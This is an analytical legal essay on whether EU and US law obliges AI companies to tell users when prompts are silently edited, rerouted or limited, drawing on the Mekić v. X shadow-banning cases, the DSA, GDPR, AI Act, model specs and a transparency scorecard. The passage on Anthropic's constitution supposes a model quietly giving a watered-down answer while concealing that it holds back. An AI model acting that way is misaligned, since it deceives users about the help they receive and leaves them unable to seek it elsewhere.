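Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, tested this duty against X. On 11 October 2023 he posted criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse images. The post included a news headline with the Dutch word for child pornography, and X's software restricted his account, making the same mistake as an injection detector that flags a quoted attack. He disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him stopped seeing his posts in their timelines.

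X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction, and he found out from other users. X lifted it five days later, again without telling him. He learned which post had caused it only in January 2024, from X's lawyers, after he had sued.

X argued that the main functions of his account still worked, that its terms let it withdraw paid features with or without notice, and that explaining such measures to users would be disproportionate. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected all three arguments. It held that X had broken its contract and that the terms were unfair to consumers because they let X change the service at will. It awarded Mekić $1.87, which matches six days of his monthly fee:

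$9.68 × 6/31 ≈ $1.87

The judge found that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA but refused to issue a formal declaration, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from not being told them earlier. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that the court "declared" a breach, although it made no such declaration. The court awarded Mekić money for the breach of contract. By the same method, a Codex subscriber who pays $2,400 a year and spends a week on a weaker model would get about $46, so few people would bother to sue.

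Article 17 is stricter than that sum suggests. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that providers must give reasons without being asked. Article 17 has narrow exceptions for misleading commercial content and law enforcement, but none for the general worry that explanations help bad actors. If it applies to AI companies, it therefore gives them little support for withholding explanations on that ground.

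### Whether a private prompt is covered

Article 17 binds only hosting services, which store information that users provide and ask them to store. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT qualifies because users write the prompts and expect to find them in their chat history. They acknowledge that Philipp Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that the model, not the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to treat the answers as hosted content, but it is less convincing for the prompts. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025), doubts that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three main categories.

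On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, after OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

This label means that Article 14 applies, but it doesn't determine whether Article 17 does, because the DSA leaves open whether search engines are hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are, partly because search engines store users' queries to personalise results.

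The designation may not cover ordinary conversations. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, asking ChatGPT to list election candidates should fall under it, but discussing whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Whether it counts would matter for the bank employee, who made no web search.

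Even if ChatGPT is a hosting service, a user would have to show that the change to their prompt was a restriction covered by Article 17. Deleting a sentence from a private prompt may not count as "removal of content", because the article lists removal as a way of limiting visibility and the prompt is shown only to the model. Adding a hidden reminder doesn't remove any content. The user would have a better argument after losing access to a model, because Article 17 also covers partial suspension of a service.

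Article 17 also applies only if the company acted because it considered the user's text illegal or against its terms. Anthropic could say that it sent "What is protein?" to a weaker model as a precaution, without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. Article 17 therefore seems more likely to help someone whose account is restricted for suspected misuse than someone whose email has a sentence removed.

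Article 14 is easier to apply but gives users less. A company could comply by announcing that it sometimes edits prompts, without saying when. The announcement must be clear and easy to find, so a notice on page 13 of a 319-page system card would not be enough.

Restrictions can also be hard to prove. Other X users could search for Mekić's name and see that his account was missing, but Leerssen warns that subtler restrictions are harder for users to demonstrate. It is even harder to show that a sentence was deleted from a private prompt. Outside auditors may have more success. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the extra duties that come with designation, including independent audits and data access for vetted researchers.

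### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It applies only if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The company must then explain the decision's logic and likely consequences, and in most cases let the person contest the decision.

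Mekić also sued X under this law, and the same court ruled on 4 July (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024). X argued that the decision wasn't automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court replied that nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. It considered the effect significant because he used the account professionally and being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. The court accepted that X could restrict an account while it investigated, but held that X should have told him at the time.

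A Belgian case shows where the threshold for a significant effect might lie. Stolle (2024), in *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, reports that the Ghent Court of Appeal considered several penalties on a politician's Facebook page and counted only the hidden reduction in his reach as a significant effect. The court found the deleted posts and warning labels unlawful too, because Meta hadn't properly informed users about automated decisions. Leerssen puts the damages at about €27,279. The politician could point to advertising he had bought to reach his own followers, which is much easier to price than a worse answer from an AI system.

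A user whose prompt was changed would have to show that software alone made a decision about them, using their personal data, and that it affected them significantly. A user who got one bland answer would probably fail this test, but a penetration tester who lost a client because of weeks of mistaken flags would have a stronger case.

The bank's customer might also have a better claim than the employee, since she could lose her savings account over the deleted sentence. The bank would reply that a person read the summary and made the decision, but that might not be enough if the employee simply followed the summary. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. No court seems to have extended this reasoning to an AI summary.

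The right to see one's own data is easier to use because it doesn't depend on a significant effect. After the 2024 ruling, X gave Mekić its internal moderation notes with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on these redactions on 14 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data*. The judges read the full notes, and ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that they rejected most of X's claims to secrecy. X had to identify a concrete risk, and its claim that the labels on Mekić's account might help people evade its systems was too general. It did identify such a risk for the exact times of automated actions, which could have shown bots how fast its systems respond.

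On this reasoning, a Codex user in the EU could ask OpenAI for the cybersecurity flags on their account. But the user would first have to suspect that they had been flagged, and a company that keeps no record of a sentence it deleted from a user's prompt would have nothing to disclose.

### The AI Act and misleading omissions

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, and to mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text. These transparency duties don't require companies to tell users when their input has been rewritten. A chatbot that tells users it is an AI meets the first duty even if it then rewrites their question and answers the new version.

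Article 50 also requires notice of emotion recognition, which the Act defines as using biometric data, such as a face or voice. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a system that reads typed messages, such as ChatGPT's router for emotional messages. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' abilities and limits for businesses that build on them, but not to give that documentation to the people who use the finished product.

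A user could at most invoke Article 5, which bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques. The user would have to show that the technique seriously distorted their decision and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The client who printed dangerous manuals might prove the harm, but a court would probably see the sanitizer as faulty rather than deceptive.

Consumer law is more promising for people who pay. Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it leaves out important information that the average consumer needs, and doing so is likely to change a decision about a purchase, such as whether to keep or cancel a subscription. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly counts as leaving it out.

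A ChatGPT subscriber who paid to choose GPT-4o would have a fairly strong argument, because OpenAI sometimes overrode that choice without saying so, and some subscribers would have cancelled if they had known. A Fable 5 subscriber would have a weaker argument. Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits affected 0.03% of traffic, so it could argue that knowing about them wouldn't have changed the average customer's decision. The bank employee couldn't use the directive, because it protects consumers and the employee was using the chatbot for work.

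Users might also challenge the contract, as Mekić did. His case suggests that a clause letting a company change a paid service at any time won't necessarily protect the company. But the result depends on the wording and the court. The judges in Ghent upheld Meta's terms as clear and valid, but found that Meta had applied the hidden restriction in bad faith.

### US procurement and state rules

Similarly, under US consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against an omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. Individuals can't sue under that federal law, but many states have their own versions that let them.

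The federal rule that comes closest to addressing hidden prompts applies only to AI that the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which gives the example of Gemini-style pictures that changed the race of historical figures. The order requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A supplier can disclose its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents to show that it is open about any political judgments built into its model.

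The word "or" allows a supplier to disclose evaluations and keep the system prompt secret. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 tells agencies to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, instructions for users and a way to report bad outputs. A civil servant would not learn from any of these that a filter had trimmed a particular prompt they wrote.

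California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires more direct disclosure to the public. Developers of the most powerful models must publish a report with each new model, including any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules would encourage a company to mention a limit like Fable 5's in a public document, as Anthropic did, but they don't require a notice beside the answer.

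### What companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have written stricter rules for their models than these laws set for the companies. OpenAI's rules are in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should by default not mislead users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

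Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude decline all or part of a task without always giving its reasons, but requires it to be open about declining. Giving a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise counts as dishonesty. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, so that users can look elsewhere, even if the business that deployed it would prefer silence.

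Five months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with limits that did to users roughly what the constitution forbids Claude to do. Whether this broke the rule depends on the method. If the system added an instruction to stay vague, Claude could read it and, under the constitution, should have told the user it was holding back. If the system instead altered Claude's calculations with a steering vector, Claude might have given the best answer it could and so had nothing to disclose.

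The same gap exists for other filters. Both documents govern the model's conduct, so they don't directly cover a sanitizer or router that acts before the model sees the text. A model can honestly summarise an email that a filter has trimmed, and GPT-5.2 doesn't deceive anyone by answering a message that a router sent it. Users can't enforce either document as a contract, though a court might treat both as public claims about the product. A company could close the gap by applying the same rule to its whole service, and Anthropic moved in that direction when it made the Fable 5 limits visible.

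### The Silent Updates scorecard

Outsiders learn how a service has changed mainly from public documents, which are often incomplete. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) measured these gaps for nine companies that sell access to their own models. It defines a silent update as a change to a released AI system that materially affects what users experience, without matching public disclosure. An unannounced change to a safety classifier or router counts, even if the model stays the same.

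A silent update differs from a silent alteration, which concerns what one user is told at the time. Fable 5's hidden limits were disclosed in a public system card, so they would probably not count as a silent update, although the people they affected got no notice.

The scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points. OpenAI scored 23, Anthropic 20 and Meta, in last place, 8. These are some of the results:

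| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety results with figures | 7 of 9 |
| Points out safety-related changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| States which exact version runs its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |
| Allows outside benchmarking under its terms | 3 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 points, which Abraham and Bucknall report as 44.4% of the maximum. That percentage is based on a maximum of 37 points for all nine companies, but Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 because some questions didn't apply to them. Using each company's own maximum raises the average to 45.0% and moves Cohere from second place to first.

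One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. Changing one disputed yes-or-no answer would shift a company's result by almost three percentage points, enough to change the order in which OpenAI and Cohere rank. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

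They explain that they didn't measure routing because no company in the sample discloses it in API responses. That looks too broad, because OpenAI and Anthropic both document some disclosure, at least for safety fallbacks. OpenAI's early guide told Codex users that the model answering a rerouted request would be visible "in API request logs", and Anthropic's fallback responses name the model that answered.

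Abraham and Bucknall may have meant the less visible choice of which server or configuration handles a request. They are also right that developers have only the company's word for which model answered. A developer can see that the response is labeled Opus but can't check which system prompt or classifier ran with it.

One proposal would require companies to log every change to system prompts, classifiers and routers, and disclose it within a fixed period. The argument for it is that current governance rules mostly cover the model, while many changes happen in the software around it. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to announce ChatGPT's safety router when it began using the router, instead of leaving subscribers to discover it. The bank employee would still need a separate notice, because a log of changes to a sanitizer doesn't show which sentence the sanitizer removed from an email.
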